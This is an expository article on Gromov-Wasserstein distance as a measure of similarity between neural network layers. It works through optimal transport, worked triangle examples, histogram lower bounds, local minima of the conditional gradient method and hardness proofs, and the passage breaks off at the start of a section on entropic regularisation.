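# Gromov-Wasserstein Distance as a Measure of Functional Similarity Between Neural Network Layers

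## Layers, activations and what it means for two layers to do the same thing

The Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) distance measures how much two sets of points differ in shape. It depends only on the distances between points within each set, so the two sets can lie in different spaces, even ones with different numbers of dimensions. In *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) proposed using it to measure how similar two neural network layers are, and so to judge which layers compute the same function. Whether comparing shapes can support that judgement depends on what a layer produces and what "the same function" means.

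### What a layer produces

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. A typical layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by a table of learned weights, applies a simple nonlinear step and passes the result to the next layer. Each number in the result is the output of one neuron, and the number of neurons is the layer's width. The vector a layer produces for a particular input is its activation for that input.

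The transformer, the design behind most current language models, arranges these functions in blocks. A text enters as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step turns each token into a vector. Each block then applies an attention step and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention step moves information between tokens. It uses three weight matrices to calculate a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much of the second token's value is passed to the first. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own matrices. The MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, applying a matrix, then a nonlinear function, then a second matrix.

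Neither step replaces the vector it receives. In the form that Gao and colleagues give, with the usual weights of 1,

$$\hat{X} = X_{\text{in}} + \text{MHA}(\text{Norm}(X_{\text{in}})), \qquad X_{\text{out}} = \hat{X} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(\hat{X})),$$

where MHA is the multi-head attention step and Norm brings the vectors to a standard scale. Each step adds its output to what came in, so a running sum passes through the whole network. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

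The word "layer" is looser than "block" in this literature. Gao and colleagues count any intermediate quantity as a layer. Each block in their small test transformers has four attention heads, and each head contributes six layers, including its queries, keys, values and attention weights. The rest of the block contributes seven more, for a total of 31 per block and 93 in a three-block network. The residual stream has width 128, each head has dimension 32, and the hidden layer of the MLP has 512 neurons.

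To study a layer, a researcher feeds the network a fixed list of n inputs and records the layer's activations for each one. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents the result as a table with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons, and the n points together are the layer's activation set. The same n inputs produce one such set at every layer. Some layers, such as those in a transformer, produce a table for each input, with one row per token. The researcher must first reduce that table to one vector, for instance by averaging over tokens or joining the rows end to end. An activation set covers only the inputs on the list, so two layers that look alike on restaurant reviews may differ on computer code.

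### Why two layers cannot simply be subtracted

Subtracting one layer's activations from another's for each input and adding up the differences is not a reliable way to compare two layers. The subtraction is undefined when the layers have different widths, such as 32 and 512. Even when the widths match, the result depends on the order of the neurons, which is arbitrary, as Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*.

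Suppose a layer has two neurons whose activations are (3, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for another. If we swap the two neurons and the matching weights in the next layer, the network still computes the same function. But the activations become (0, 3) and (1, 0), so the Euclidean distance between the old and new activations is about 4.2 for the first input and 1.4 for the second, even though the two layers differ only in the order of their neurons.

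One important exception is a single transformer, where every block adds to the same residual stream, so the coordinates plausibly mean the same thing from one block to the next. *Tracing Representation Progression* reports that inside individual transformers, plain cosine similarity, which measures the angle between an input's activations at two layers, captures the similarity between layers and agrees with more elaborate measures. Gao and colleagues disagree, considering it very unlikely that two layers share a space even when their widths match, since the layers probably capture different content. A measure that works without shared coordinates is most clearly needed for quantities inside a block and for layers of different networks, and less so for the outputs of successive blocks.

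### Three senses of "the same function"

Researchers use "functional similarity" for at least three things, and a pair of layers or networks can pass one test and fail another.

In the plainest sense, two networks are functionally similar if they give similar outputs. Klabunde and colleagues use the term this way and contrast it with representational similarity, which concerns activations inside the network. Outputs are easy to compare because their coordinates have fixed meanings. For example, the "ship" column of an image classifier's output means the same thing in every model. A measure that ignored the order of columns would be useless here, since it would treat a confident "ship" and a confident "frog" as equivalent. If two networks give different outputs, their activations must differ somewhere, unless the final classification layer alone accounts for the gap. But networks with similar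 outputs can still have quite dissimilar activations.

In a different sense, two layers are alike if the same information about the input can be read from both, whatever form it takes. The usual test is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity from a layer's activations. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a more demanding test called model stitching, in which the experimenter takes activations from one network, passes them through a trained affine map (a linear map plus a shift) and feeds the result into the same layer of another network. If the second network still performs well, its later layers can use what the first network's earlier layers produced.

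Gao and colleagues instead treat each layer as a function of the network's input, and call two layers similar if their functions take similar values on the same inputs, up to some allowed transformation. Each function includes everything the network computes from its input through that layer, not just the layer's own operation. If two successive blocks each square their input, they perform the same operation, but their outputs are x² and x⁴, which are different functions of the network's input x. A block that barely changes its input counts as functionally similar to the block before it.

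The phrase "up to some allowed transformation" carries most of the weight in this definition. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates:

- reordering the neurons
- rotating or reflecting the whole set of points
- shifting it
- scaling it uniformly
- applying any invertible linear map, with or without a shift

Reordering, rotation, reflection and shifting are isometries, which leave every distance between points unchanged. Uniform scaling multiplies all distances by one factor, and a general linear map can distort them in almost any way. Researchers disagree about which of these transformations a similarity measure should ignore. Some, as the survey recounts, argue for ignoring every invertible linear map, since the next linear layer could undo it without changing the network's behaviour. Others object that this ignores too much. When a layer has more neurons than there are inputs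 on the list, some linear map will carry almost any activation set onto almost any other, so almost all layers would count as the same.

Whether two layers count as doing the same thing depends on the definition chosen, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. They regard a layer that holds sin(x) and one that holds sin²(x) as strongly similar, and note that no linear transformation captures the similarity. No isometry captures it either, because over a full cycle sin(x) covers an interval of length 2 and sin²(x) covers an interval of length 1. The GW distance is zero only when an isometry can map one set onto the other, so it would be greater than zero here.

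### Known and unknown targets

How to look for a function inside a network depends on whether the researcher already has a candidate, which Gao and colleagues call a target. For example, if a network adds numbers in several stages, a natural target is the first intermediate sum. The researcher can train a probe to predict that sum from each layer and see where the error is lowest. A linear probe finds the target only where the layer represents it in a simple form. A nonlinear probe can find it in more complex forms, but the more powerful the probe is, the more of the computation it may be doing itself.

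The intermediate targets of a trained network are usually unknown, and there are unlimited quantities one could try. Without a target, one cannot train a probe. Gao and colleagues therefore compare the layers with one another. A run of layers with small distances between them probably belongs to one component, and a large distance may mark where the next component begins. This comparison can only suggest where to look for a function, without identifying what the function is.

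### Measures that pair each input with itself

Measures for comparing layers without shared coordinates before the GW proposal include representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment and the Procrustes distance. All three use a fixed correspondence, matching each input's activation in one layer to the same input's activation in the other.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the matrix of distances between every pair of points in each layer's activation set, then correlates the two layers' matrices. Williams and colleagues give Spearman's rank correlation as the traditional choice, which makes RSA unaffected by any isometry or by any stretching that keeps the distances in the same order. A related method, which Gao and colleagues call RSM, takes the numerical difference between the two matrices instead of their correlation.

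Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced centered kernel alignment (CKA) in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). CKA also builds one table per layer, but fills it with similarities between inputs. In the common linear version, these are dot products of the inputs' activations after subtracting the mean. CKA then scores how similar the two layers' tables are, from 0 to 1. The score does not change when a layer's activations are rotated, reflected, shifted or uniformly scaled. Researchers often plot the scores as a heatmap with the layers along both axes, as in Google Research's *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, and the GW experiments use the same kind of plot.

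The Procrustes distance compares the activations directly. It centres both sets, finds the rotation or reflection that brings one as close as possible to the other, and measures the distance that remains. The version that Williams and colleagues define does not change when either set is rotated, reflected or shifted, but it does depend on overall size. When the widths differ, the researcher first has to pad the narrower layer with zeros or compress both to a common width.

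Williams and colleagues also point out that CKA and RSA, unlike the Procrustes distance, can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. This matters for sorting layers into groups. Without the rule, layer A can be close to B, and B close to C, while A and C are far apart, so grouping the three means little.

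### Optimal transport

The GW distance comes from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that compares objects "by asking how mass should move" (Peyré, 2025, *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*).

Suppose there are 10 kilograms of sand at position 0 on a line and 10 at position 4, with positions in metres, and someone wants 15 kilograms at position 1 and 5 at position 6. The work needed to move sand is its mass times the distance it moves. The plan with the least work moves all the sand at 0 to position 1, which takes 10 units. It also moves 5 kilograms from 4 to 1, which takes 15 units, and 5 from 4 to 6, which takes 10, for a total of 35. A worse plan moves 5 kilograms from 0 to 6 and all the other sand to 1, for a total of 65. A coupling is a table of how much sand goes from each starting point to each destination. The simplest form of the Wasserstein distance is the least work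 over all couplings divided by the total mass, which here is 35/20, or 1.75.

In an activation set, each point has equal weight. Optimal transport drops the fixed correspondence, so an input's activation in one layer need not go to the same input's activation in the other. But every cost in the example depends on the distance from a starting point to a destination, which is defined only if both lie in the same space. There is no such distance between a point with 32 coordinates and one with 512. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) describes how the GW distance avoids this problem by comparing distances within one set with distances within the other, without using any distance between the two sets.

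### The IBM proposal

Tian Gao, Amit Dhurandhar, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy and Dennis Wei of IBM Research posted their paper on 21 October 2024 and a revision on 1 February 2025. They work on mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers study a network's internals to work out which algorithm it has learned. Most such work takes long manual effort and a good guess about the algorithm. Gao and colleagues wanted an automatic first step that would estimate how many distinct functions a network contains and which layers belong to each, so that people could examine the parts one at a time.

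Other researchers had already compared layers with the ordinary Wasserstein distance, and some had used the GW distance when merging separate models into one. Gao and colleagues knew of nobody who had used it to look for sub-networks. They later retitled the paper *Representation Similarity Reveals Implicit Layer Grouping in Neural Networks*, and the new abstract refers to "layer groupings" instead of sub-networks. The change is sensible because a table of distances can show directly that certain layers resemble one another, but concluding that they form a unit with its own function requires a further inference. Gao and colleagues list that inference among their limitations, writing that the approach "assumes the proposed distances correctly represent the functional similarities". Others have since used the measure for narrower purposes. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), for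 example, uses it to cross-check a map of layers drawn with CKA.

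## How the Gromov-Wasserstein distance works and what it ignores

The GW distance began as a tool for matching shapes. Mémoli (2011), in *Gromov–Wasserstein Distances and the Metric Approach to Object Matching*, wanted to compare objects such as scanned animals and protein molecules regardless of how they were positioned. Biologists widely believe that proteins with similar shapes tend to have similar functions, and Gao and colleagues hope something similar is true of layers.

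Mémoli describes an object as a metric measure space, which consists of a set of points, the distance between each pair, and a weight for each point. An activation set fits this description, usually with Euclidean distances and a weight of 1/n for each of its n inputs.

### From two distance matrices to one number

Suppose a layer with two neurons maps input 1 to (0, 0), input 2 to (3, 0) and input 3 to (0, 4). The three points form a right triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and the layer's distance matrix is

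$$D_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 & 4 \\ 3 & 0 & 5 \\ 4 & 5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rest of the calculation doesn't use the coordinates. A second layer may have 512 neurons, but its distance matrix D₂ for the same three inputs is also three-by-three, so the matrices are the same size even though the layers differ in width.

A coupling π is a matrix whose entry π(i, j) is the weight linking input i in the first layer to input j in the second. Each row and column must sum to 1/3, the weight of each input. The fixed correspondence is the coupling with 1/3 in each diagonal cell and zeros elsewhere. Other couplings swap inputs or split one input's weight among several.

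With no distance between the two layers' points to serve as the cost of a single link, the GW distance assigns a cost to two links at a time. If one link joins i to j and another joins k to l, the distance between i and k in the first layer should equal the distance between j and l in the second. The cost is the squared difference between those two distances, multiplied by the weights of both links. Adding up over all pairs of links, and choosing the coupling that makes the total smallest, gives

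$$\mathrm{GW}^2 = \min_{\pi} \sum_{i,j,k,l} \big(D_1(i,k) - D_2(j,l)\big)^2 \, \pi_{ij}\, \pi_{kl}.$$

Peyré interprets the sum as the expected squared distortion between two links drawn at random from the coupling.

The distance takes the minimum over all couplings because a poor coupling can give a nonzero mismatch even between identical layers. If the second layer is an exact copy of the first, the coupling that spreads the weight evenly, with 1/9 in every cell, has a squared mismatch of 8.0, while the diagonal coupling has a mismatch of zero.

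Finding the best coupling is hard for large sets, but three inputs are few enough to check by hand. When both sets have the same number of equally weighted points and the distances are Euclidean, the mismatch is a concave function of the coupling, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the allowed region. The corners are the one-to-one matchings, and three inputs have only six of them.

Authors define the distance differently. Gao and colleagues use the formula above without a square root. Beier, Beinert and Steidl (2021), in *On a linear Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, take the root. Mémoli takes the root and halves it, as does *The Ultrametric Gromov-Wasserstein Distance* (Mémoli, Munk and colleagues, 2021). For the triangle above and a copy twice as large, these conventions give 11.11, 3.33 and 1.67. Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires knowing which convention each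 paper follows.

### When the distance is zero

Mémoli proved that the GW distance is zero exactly when some isometry carries one set onto the other and preserves the weights. One direction is easy to prove. If such an isometry exists, linking every point to its image makes all distances agree, so the mismatch is zero.

For the other direction, suppose the smallest mismatch is zero. Every term in the sum is a square times two non-negative weights, so each term must be zero. Whenever the coupling links i to j and k to l, the distance from i to k must therefore equal the distance from j to l. If the coupling split point i between two points j and l, the distance between j and l would have to equal the distance from i to itself, which is zero, so j and l would be the same point. The same argument works in reverse, so the coupling is a one-to-one matching. This matching preserves distances, and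 because each point's whole weight goes to a single partner, it also preserves weights.

Weights affect the GW distance even when every input has the same weight, because a layer can give several inputs identical activations, and those inputs then form a single, heavier point. For example, two layers might each map four inputs onto two points a distance of 1 apart. One layer maps two inputs to each point, while the other maps one input to one point and three to the other. The distance between the points is the same in both layers, but the squared GW distance between the layers is 0.375.

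Peyré notes that in Euclidean space, a matching that preserves all distances always extends to a rotation, reflection or shift of the whole set. A layer with 512 neurons can therefore be at Gromov-Wasserstein distance zero from one with 32, but only if its activations lie in a flat subspace of at most 32 dimensions and form a rigid copy of the narrower layer's activations.

Mémoli's theorem also establishes the triangle inequality, which CKA and RSA can violate. Peyré proves it by chaining two couplings. If one coupling links layer A to layer B and another links B to C, following the links through B produces a coupling from A to C. This coupling may not be the best one, but its root-mean-square mismatch is at most the sum of the other two couplings' mismatches.

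The GW distance satisfies the triangle inequality, but its square does not. Take the 3-4-5 triangle at one, two and three times its original size. The squared GW distance is 11.11 between the small and medium triangles and between the medium and large ones, but 44.44 between the small and large ones, twice what the inequality allows. The square roots are 3.33, 3.33 and 6.67, which meet the limit exactly. Gao and colleagues list the triangle inequality among the advantages of their measure, but their formula defines the squared distance, which does not satisfy it. This matters little for a heatmap, since taking square roots changes the contrast but not the order of the layer pairs. However, a grouping method that relies on the inequality needs the square root.

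### One triangle and four changes to it

The table below compares the 3-4-5 triangle with four versions of a second layer. The fixed correspondence and GW columns show squared mismatches, where 0 means identical. RSA here is Spearman's rank correlation between the distances. A perfect score is 1 for both RSA and linear CKA.

| Second layer | Distances d₁₂, d₁₃, d₂₃ | Fixed correspondence | GW | RSA | CKA |
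|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated copy | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same triangle, inputs permuted | 5, 3, 4 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.65 |
| All distances doubled | 6, 8, 10 | 11.11 | 11.11 | 1 | 1 |
| One leg stretched | 6, 4, 7.21 | 3.09 | 2.20 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

A rotation changes no distance, so all four measures treat the rotated copy as identical to the original.

In the permuted version, the second layer contains the same triangle, but the inputs occupy different corners. Under the fixed correspondence, the three distances differ by 2, 1 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 6. Each pair appears twice in the sum with weight 1/9, so the mismatch is 12/9, or 1.33. The GW coupling links input 1 to input 3, input 2 to input 1, and input 3 to input 2. Every distance then agrees, so the mismatch is zero and the two layers are the same by the GW distance. RSA gives −0.5 on the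 same data, which is lower than the score expected for unrelated layers.

Doubling all the distances has the opposite effect. RSA and CKA are unaffected by uniform scaling and give perfect scores, while the GW distance is the largest in the table. Rearranging the inputs can't reduce the GW distance, because each side of the small triangle is already paired with the corresponding side of the enlarged one. Dividing each distance matrix by its mean beforehand reduces the GW distance to zero.

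The last row comes from doubling the horizontal coordinate, which moves input 2 from (3, 0) to (6, 0) and leaves the other inputs where they were. Matching each input to itself gives a squared mismatch of 3.09. The GW optimum is lower, at 2.20, because it matches input 2 to input 3 and input 3 to input 2, so that the sides 3, 4 and 5 line up with 4, 6 and 7.21 in order of length. This matching is wrong, since no inputs swapped places between the layers. The best coupling minimizes the mismatch between two shapes and need not show where each input went.

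### Reordering neurons and reordering inputs

In this literature, "permutation" can mean reordering a layer's neurons or reordering the inputs. Reordering the neurons is an isometry, so it leaves the distance matrix unchanged. Reordering the inputs shuffles the matrix's rows and columns, which keeps the geometric arrangement of the points but changes which input each point represents.

Gao and colleagues describe each dimension of a representation as a node in a graph and write of finding the "best permutation of representation dimensions", but their formula matches inputs. Its distance matrices have one row and one column per input. Matching dimensions would require a different measure, based on distances between neurons, with a 32-by-32 table for one layer and a 512-by-512 table for another.

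Gao and colleagues also cite the arbitrary order of neurons as a reason for choosing the GW distance. This justifies using distance matrices but not adding a coupling, because D₁ and D₂ already don't depend on neuron order. RSA and CKA also ignore neuron order, without searching over couplings. Of the measures in the table, only GW ignores the order of the inputs. They count this as a strength that lets the distance capture "much richer transformations" between layers.

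The GW distance does not require a known correspondence between the points it compares, which is useful when the researcher doesn't have one. In biology, for example, one experiment may measure gene activity in some cells while another measures the accessibility of DNA in different cells, with no record of which cells correspond. Peyré cites this as a natural use for the GW distance, since the coupling supplies the missing correspondence. But when comparing two layers of one network, the researcher already knows which activations come from the same input, and the GW distance ignores this information.

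The freedom to reassign inputs can only make layers look more alike. Mémoli proved that the GW distance never exceeds the difference between the two distance matrices under the fixed correspondence, because that correspondence is one of the couplings in the minimisation. RSM, the baseline that subtracts one distance matrix from the other, uses the fixed correspondence. If both measures use the same scaling and the same kind of average, any amount by which GW is lower than RSM comes from reassigning inputs. Reassignment accounts for all of the 1.33 in the permuted triangle and 0.89 of the 3.09 in the stretched one.

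A similar inequality connects GW with the Procrustes distance. Peyré shows that for two sets in the same Euclidean space, the root of the squared GW distance is at most twice the root-mean-square gap that remains after the best rotation, reflection, shift and rematching. The Procrustes distance keeps the original matching, which cannot reduce that gap. Layers with a small Procrustes distance therefore also have a small GW distance, but the permuted triangle shows that layers with a small GW distance can have a large Procrustes distance.

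Gao and colleagues argue that the GW distance can account for changes in an input's nearest neighbours from one block of a network to another. They took three restaurant reviews and found each one's five nearest neighbours in every block of BERT, a language model with 12 transformer blocks. They then measured the overlap between the neighbour lists of different blocks by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct ones. The overlap ranged from 0 to 0.43 and averaged about 0.27, so most neighbours changed from block to block. The GW distance can detect such changes only when they alter the shape of the whole set. It depends on how many near and far neighbours the points have and how those are arranged, not on which inputs the neighbours are. In the permuted triangle, for example, input 1's nearest neighbour changes from input 2 to input 3, and input 2's from input 1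 to input 3, but the GW distance stays at zero.

### Size and unequal stretching

Mémoli's bounds give a way to tell how much of a GW distance comes from shape and how much from size. The size of an activation set here means the root mean square of all the entries in its distance matrix, including the zeros, which is 3.33 for the 3-4-5 triangle. In unhalved form, the square root of the squared GW distance is at least the difference between the two sets' sizes and at most their sum.

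The doubled triangle has size 6.67, so its distance from the original must be at least 3.33. The actual distance is exactly 3.33, so the difference in size accounts for all of it. The stretched triangle has size 4.81, which gives a lower bound of 1.47, and the actual root distance is 1.48. The stretch visibly changed the triangle's proportions, but almost all of the GW distance comes from the increase in size.

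Because of the upper bound, two layers that each have size 0.1 can have a root distance of at most 0.2, whatever their shapes. Attention weights, which Gao and colleagues count among the layers of a transformer, lie between 0 and 1, while the residual stream has no such limit. Without a correction for scale, two sets of attention weights may look close merely because both are small. A layer that maps every input to the same vector has size zero, so its root distance from any other layer equals the other layer's size.

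Gao and colleagues say that the distance is monotonic in positive scaling, and infer that similar layers should still appear closer to each other than to the rest. This holds if one factor multiplies every layer's distances, since all the squared GW values then grow by the square of that factor, but not if layers grow by different factors. For example, the squared GW distance from a 3-4-5 triangle is 0.44 to an equilateral triangle with sides of 4, but 11.11 to a triangle with the same angles as the 3-4-5 triangle and sides twice as long.

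Dividing by the mean distance removes this problem, but combined with the freedom to rematch inputs, it can nearly hide a twofold stretch along one axis. After that division, the stretched triangle has a squared mismatch of 0.040 under the fixed correspondence but only 0.0011 under GW. This is because GW lets inputs 2 and 3 trade places, and the stretched sides of 4, 6 and 7.21 are in nearly the same proportions as the original 3, 4 and 5.

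A large distance can also be misread, because it shows that the geometry changed but not whether the change was linear or nonlinear. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may reflect a highly nonlinear operation between two layers, but a linear one can also produce it. The GW distance responds to anything that changes distances between points, and most linear maps do. The doubling and the one-sided stretch, for example, are both linear, and a single weight matrix could perform either.

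### What a histogram of distances can and cannot replace

A faster way to compare two shapes is to ignore which pair of points each distance belongs to. This method sorts all the distances in each set and compares the two sorted lists entry by entry. A sorted list contains the same information as a histogram of distances with very fine bins. Mémoli proved that the gap between the two sorted lists is a lower bound on the GW distance. The bound holds because sorting gives the smallest gap of any pairing of the distances, while GW can use only the pairings that a coupling of the points produces.

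The bound is exact for triangles, because three points have three distances, and the six ways to relabel the corners produce all six orders of those distances. *Which Point Configurations are Determined by the Distribution of their Pairwise Distances?* gives the general principle. If two sets of points have equal histograms, their distances match under some permutation, but the sets are certain to have the same shape only if that permutation comes from relabelling the points. As the number of points grows, relabellings become a vanishing share of the possible permutations. Six points have 15 distances, which can be ordered in about 1.3 trillion ways, but there are only 720 ways to relabel the points.

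The gap is real, as a small example shows. Mémoli and Needham (2020), in *Gromov-Monge Quasi-metrics and Distance Distributions*, recall two sets of six points on a line:

- 0, 1, 4, 10, 12, 17
- 0, 1, 8, 11, 13, 17

In both sets, the distances are the whole numbers from 1 to 13, plus 16 and 17, each occurring exactly once. The histograms are therefore identical, but no shift or reflection turns one set into the other, so the GW distance is above zero. A second example uses closed curves. Each curve is the outline of a regular octagon with four identical triangles attached to its sides, but the arrangement of the triangles differs between the two. The outlines can have the same histogram and still differ in shape. Versions of this construction can be arbitrarily close to a perfect circle.

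A more informative summary keeps a profile for each point, which is the sorted list of its distances to all the points in its set. We can compare every profile in one set with every profile in the other, then find the matching of points that minimizes the total difference. This is an ordinary optimal transport problem, and its minimum is again a lower bound on the GW distance. For the two six-point sets, the profile bound on the squared distance is 2.22, while the plain histogram bound is zero. Matching the points in order from left to right gives a squared mismatch of 4.0, so the true squared distance lies between 2.22 and 4.0.

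Profiles, which give each point's distances to the rest, can also fail to determine how the points fit together. Mémoli constructed two sets of nine weighted points, each set made of three groups of three, in which every point of one set has a counterpart with the same profile in the other. All the lower bounds based on profiles and histograms are zero, but the GW distance is not.

Such exact coincidences are rare. Mémoli and Needham restate a theorem by Boutin and Kemper that an arbitrarily small change to any finite set of points in Euclidean space can produce a set whose histogram belongs to no other shape. For measured activations, identical histograms are therefore strong evidence of identical shape, but nearly identical histograms are much weaker evidence. If the points in the six-point example move slightly, the histograms will differ by a tiny amount while the GW distance stays roughly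 the same. A large difference between histograms does prove that two layers have different geometry.

Gao and colleagues support their measure with histograms of the distances between Yelp reviews at each of the 12 blocks of BERT, which they trained to classify the reviews as positive or negative. The histograms begin to differ at block 9, where the GW distances also begin to grow. This agreement is expected from the lower bound, since histograms that move apart force the GW distance up. Comparing the sorted distances alone, without searching for a coupling, would therefore have identified block 9. A histogram also shifts when all distances grow by the same factor, so the plot doesn't show whether the reviews were rearranged at that block or mostly spread further apart.

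## Computing the distance and judging its accuracy

With three inputs, one can find the GW distance by trying all six matchings. With 300 inputs, the number of matchings has 615 digits, so a program has to search for a good coupling and report the mismatch it reaches. If the search ends at a poor coupling, the reported value is too high. Even the exact value may not reflect how similar the layers are on inputs outside the list.

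### Why the problem is not convex

The mismatch multiplies coupling entries two at a time, so it is a quadratic function of the coupling. Minimising a quadratic function is easy when it is convex, or bowl-shaped, because any point with no downhill direction is the lowest point. Kravtsova (2024), in *Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, showed that the GW mismatch always fails the standard test for convexity, which requires that the matrix of mismatches between all pairs of links have no negative eigenvalues. This matrix has zeros on its diagonal, because a link has no mismatch with itself, and some nonzero entries elsewhere, because two links that leave the same input but end at different inputs do have a mismatch. A symmetric matrix with these two properties always has a negative eigenvalue.

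This test covers every direction, including those that would break the rule that a coupling's rows and columns have fixed sums. Peyré works out the curvature along the permitted directions when the distances are Euclidean. Let ξ be the difference between two couplings, so that each of its rows and columns sums to zero. If we expand the square in the mismatch, the terms that contain only D₁ or only D₂ cancel, which leaves

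$$Q(\xi) = -2\sum_{i,j,k,l} D_1(i,k)\,D_2(j,l)\,\xi_{ij}\,\xi_{kl}.$$

By a theorem of Schoenberg, there are points uᵢ in some other Euclidean space whose squared distances equal the plain distances in D₁, and points vⱼ that do the same for D₂. Substituting these and cancelling again gives

$$Q(\xi) = -8\,\Big\|\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top}\Big\|^2 \le 0.$$

The mismatch is therefore concave, meaning that it never curves upward between two couplings. A concave function on a line segment is lowest at one of the ends, which is why checking the one-to-one matchings was enough for the triangles. The same holds for any two layers with n equally weighted inputs. The argument also works for squared Euclidean distances and for cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance between vectors rescaled to length 1. It fails for shortest-path distances on some graphs, where a coupling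 that splits points between several partners has a lower mismatch than every one-to-one matching.

### The conditional gradient method

A common way to search for a coupling is the conditional gradient method, also called Frank-Wolfe. It replaces the quadratic problem with a series of ordinary transport problems:

1. Start from some coupling π.
2. Give each possible link from i to j a cost that measures how badly it fits the links already in π:

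$$c(i,j) = 2\sum_{k,l}\big(D_1(i,k)-D_2(j,l)\big)^2\,\pi_{kl}.$$

3. Solve the ordinary optimal transport problem with these costs to get a new coupling.
4. Move from π towards the new coupling by whatever fraction of the way lowers the mismatch most. The mismatch along this line is a quadratic function of the fraction, so a short formula gives the best one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until π is itself a cheapest coupling for its own costs.

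With Euclidean distances, concavity means that going all the way in step 4 is always a best choice. The method then moves from one matching to another with a lower mismatch until it can find no improvement. The sums in step 2 involve n⁴ terms in total, but for squared differences a program can compute them with matrix products in about n³ operations. For 500 inputs, that is 125 million operations instead of 62.5 billion.

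### Local minima and starting points

The method can stop at a coupling that is better than nearby couplings but not the best overall. This happens with two of the triangles compared earlier with the 3-4-5 triangle. The permuted triangle has the same shape, so its GW distance is zero, but if the method starts from the fixed correspondence, it stops at once and returns a squared mismatch of 1.33. For the stretched triangle, it returns 3.09, but the true value is 2.20.

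The cause is the zero distance from each point to itself. Suppose the current coupling links input 1 to input 1, and the method evaluates linking input 1 to input 2 instead. The new link is compared with the old one, which sets a distance of zero against a full-length distance and adds a penalty. This penalty favours the matching already in place. If all the distances in both layers are nearly equal, every one-to-one matching is a local minimum, so the method stays at the matching it starts from.

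Starting from the uniform coupling, which spreads the weight evenly over all links, gives the right answer for both triangles. The first transport problem then matches inputs in order of their average distance from the rest, and here that order is correct. But if every input in one layer has the same average distance from the rest, all couplings are equally good in step 3, and the method can stop at the uniform coupling. Because the mismatch is concave, the uniform coupling then has the highest mismatch of any coupling.

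The returned value is an upper bound on the true value, because no coupling has a mismatch below the minimum. Search errors can therefore only make layers look more different than they are, but the size of the error varies between layer pairs, so a heatmap can show two pairs in the wrong order. Starting from the fixed correspondence guarantees a result no higher than that correspondence's mismatch, because no step increases the mismatch. Other starts lack this guarantee but may reach a lower value, so it makes sense to run several and keep the lowest result.

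Peyré suggests matching inputs by their distance profiles as another starting point. The profile problem also gives a lower bound on the distance. If the best value found equals this bound, it is exact; otherwise, its error is at most the difference between the two.

Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026), in *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, matched two poses of a three-dimensional human figure from 500 random starts and found 25 distinct local minima. Most corresponded to mismatched body parts, such as a left limb matched to a right one. Of the 500 runs, 82% reached one of the eight best minima, and more reached the correct alignment than any other minimum. Activation sets with several clusters of similar size and spacing could produce similar mismatches.

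### The proof that the problem is hard

Researchers had long described computing the GW distance as NP-hard. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. The first formal proof that computing the GW distance is NP-hard came in October 2026, in *Graph Distortion Distances, Gromov–Hausdorff and the Hardness of Gromov–Wasserstein* (Breitung, Gervens and Pörzgen, 2026). The paper lists 14 works that had already made the claim. The usual argument was that the GW problem is a case of quadratic assignment or non-convex quadratic programming, both of which are NP-hard. This argument fails because a hard class of problems can contain easy ones. A valid proof has to show that a fast GW algorithm could be used to quickly solve a problem already known to be hard.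 An earlier version of Kravtsova's note contained an incorrect proof, which she has since removed.

Breitung and colleagues start from the Three-Partition problem, which asks whether 3m whole numbers can form m groups of three with equal sums. They build one graph containing a path for each number, with that many vertices, and another containing m equal cycles. Extra vertices connect the pieces and hold them in position. If the numbers can form equal groups, three paths fit exactly around each cycle, and the only distortion is at the ends of the paths. If they can't, at least one path has to be divided between cycles, which raises the GW distance by a measurable amount. The proof covers every exponent in the definition of the distance, but it uses shortest-path distances in graphs and doesn't address points in Euclidean space.

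*A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (Soh, November 2026) gives a simpler proof that does cover Euclidean points, for the version of GW that compares squared distances. It starts from the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to its start. One set of points represents a ring, with a squared distance of 1 between neighbours and 2 between all other pairs. The other set represents the graph, with a squared distance slightly below 2 between connected vertices and exactly 2 between all others. Soh checks that points in Euclidean space can have these squared distances. This makes the mismatch concave, so some one-to-one matching is optimal, and the best one matches as many neighbouring pairs in the ring as possible to connected pairs in the graph. The GW distance reaches a certain threshold exactly when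 the route exists.

Soh's argument also applies to plain Euclidean distances, the usual choice for layers, although Soh doesn't state the result for them. Each set has only two different distances. Taking square roots changes their values without changing which pairs are closer, and the mismatch stays concave.

These results concern the worst case. In Soh's construction the number of dimensions grows with the number of points, and nothing suggests that real activation sets resemble the sets it uses. Breitung and colleagues leave open whether approximating the GW distance is also hard. Soh notes that for small sets, slower methods based on semidefinite relaxations often find the exact minimum and prove that it is the minimum. Running them on a sample of layer pairs could show how often the faster search fails.

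### Entropic regularisation and larger sets

Many programs solve a modified problem that adds a penalty to the mismatch:

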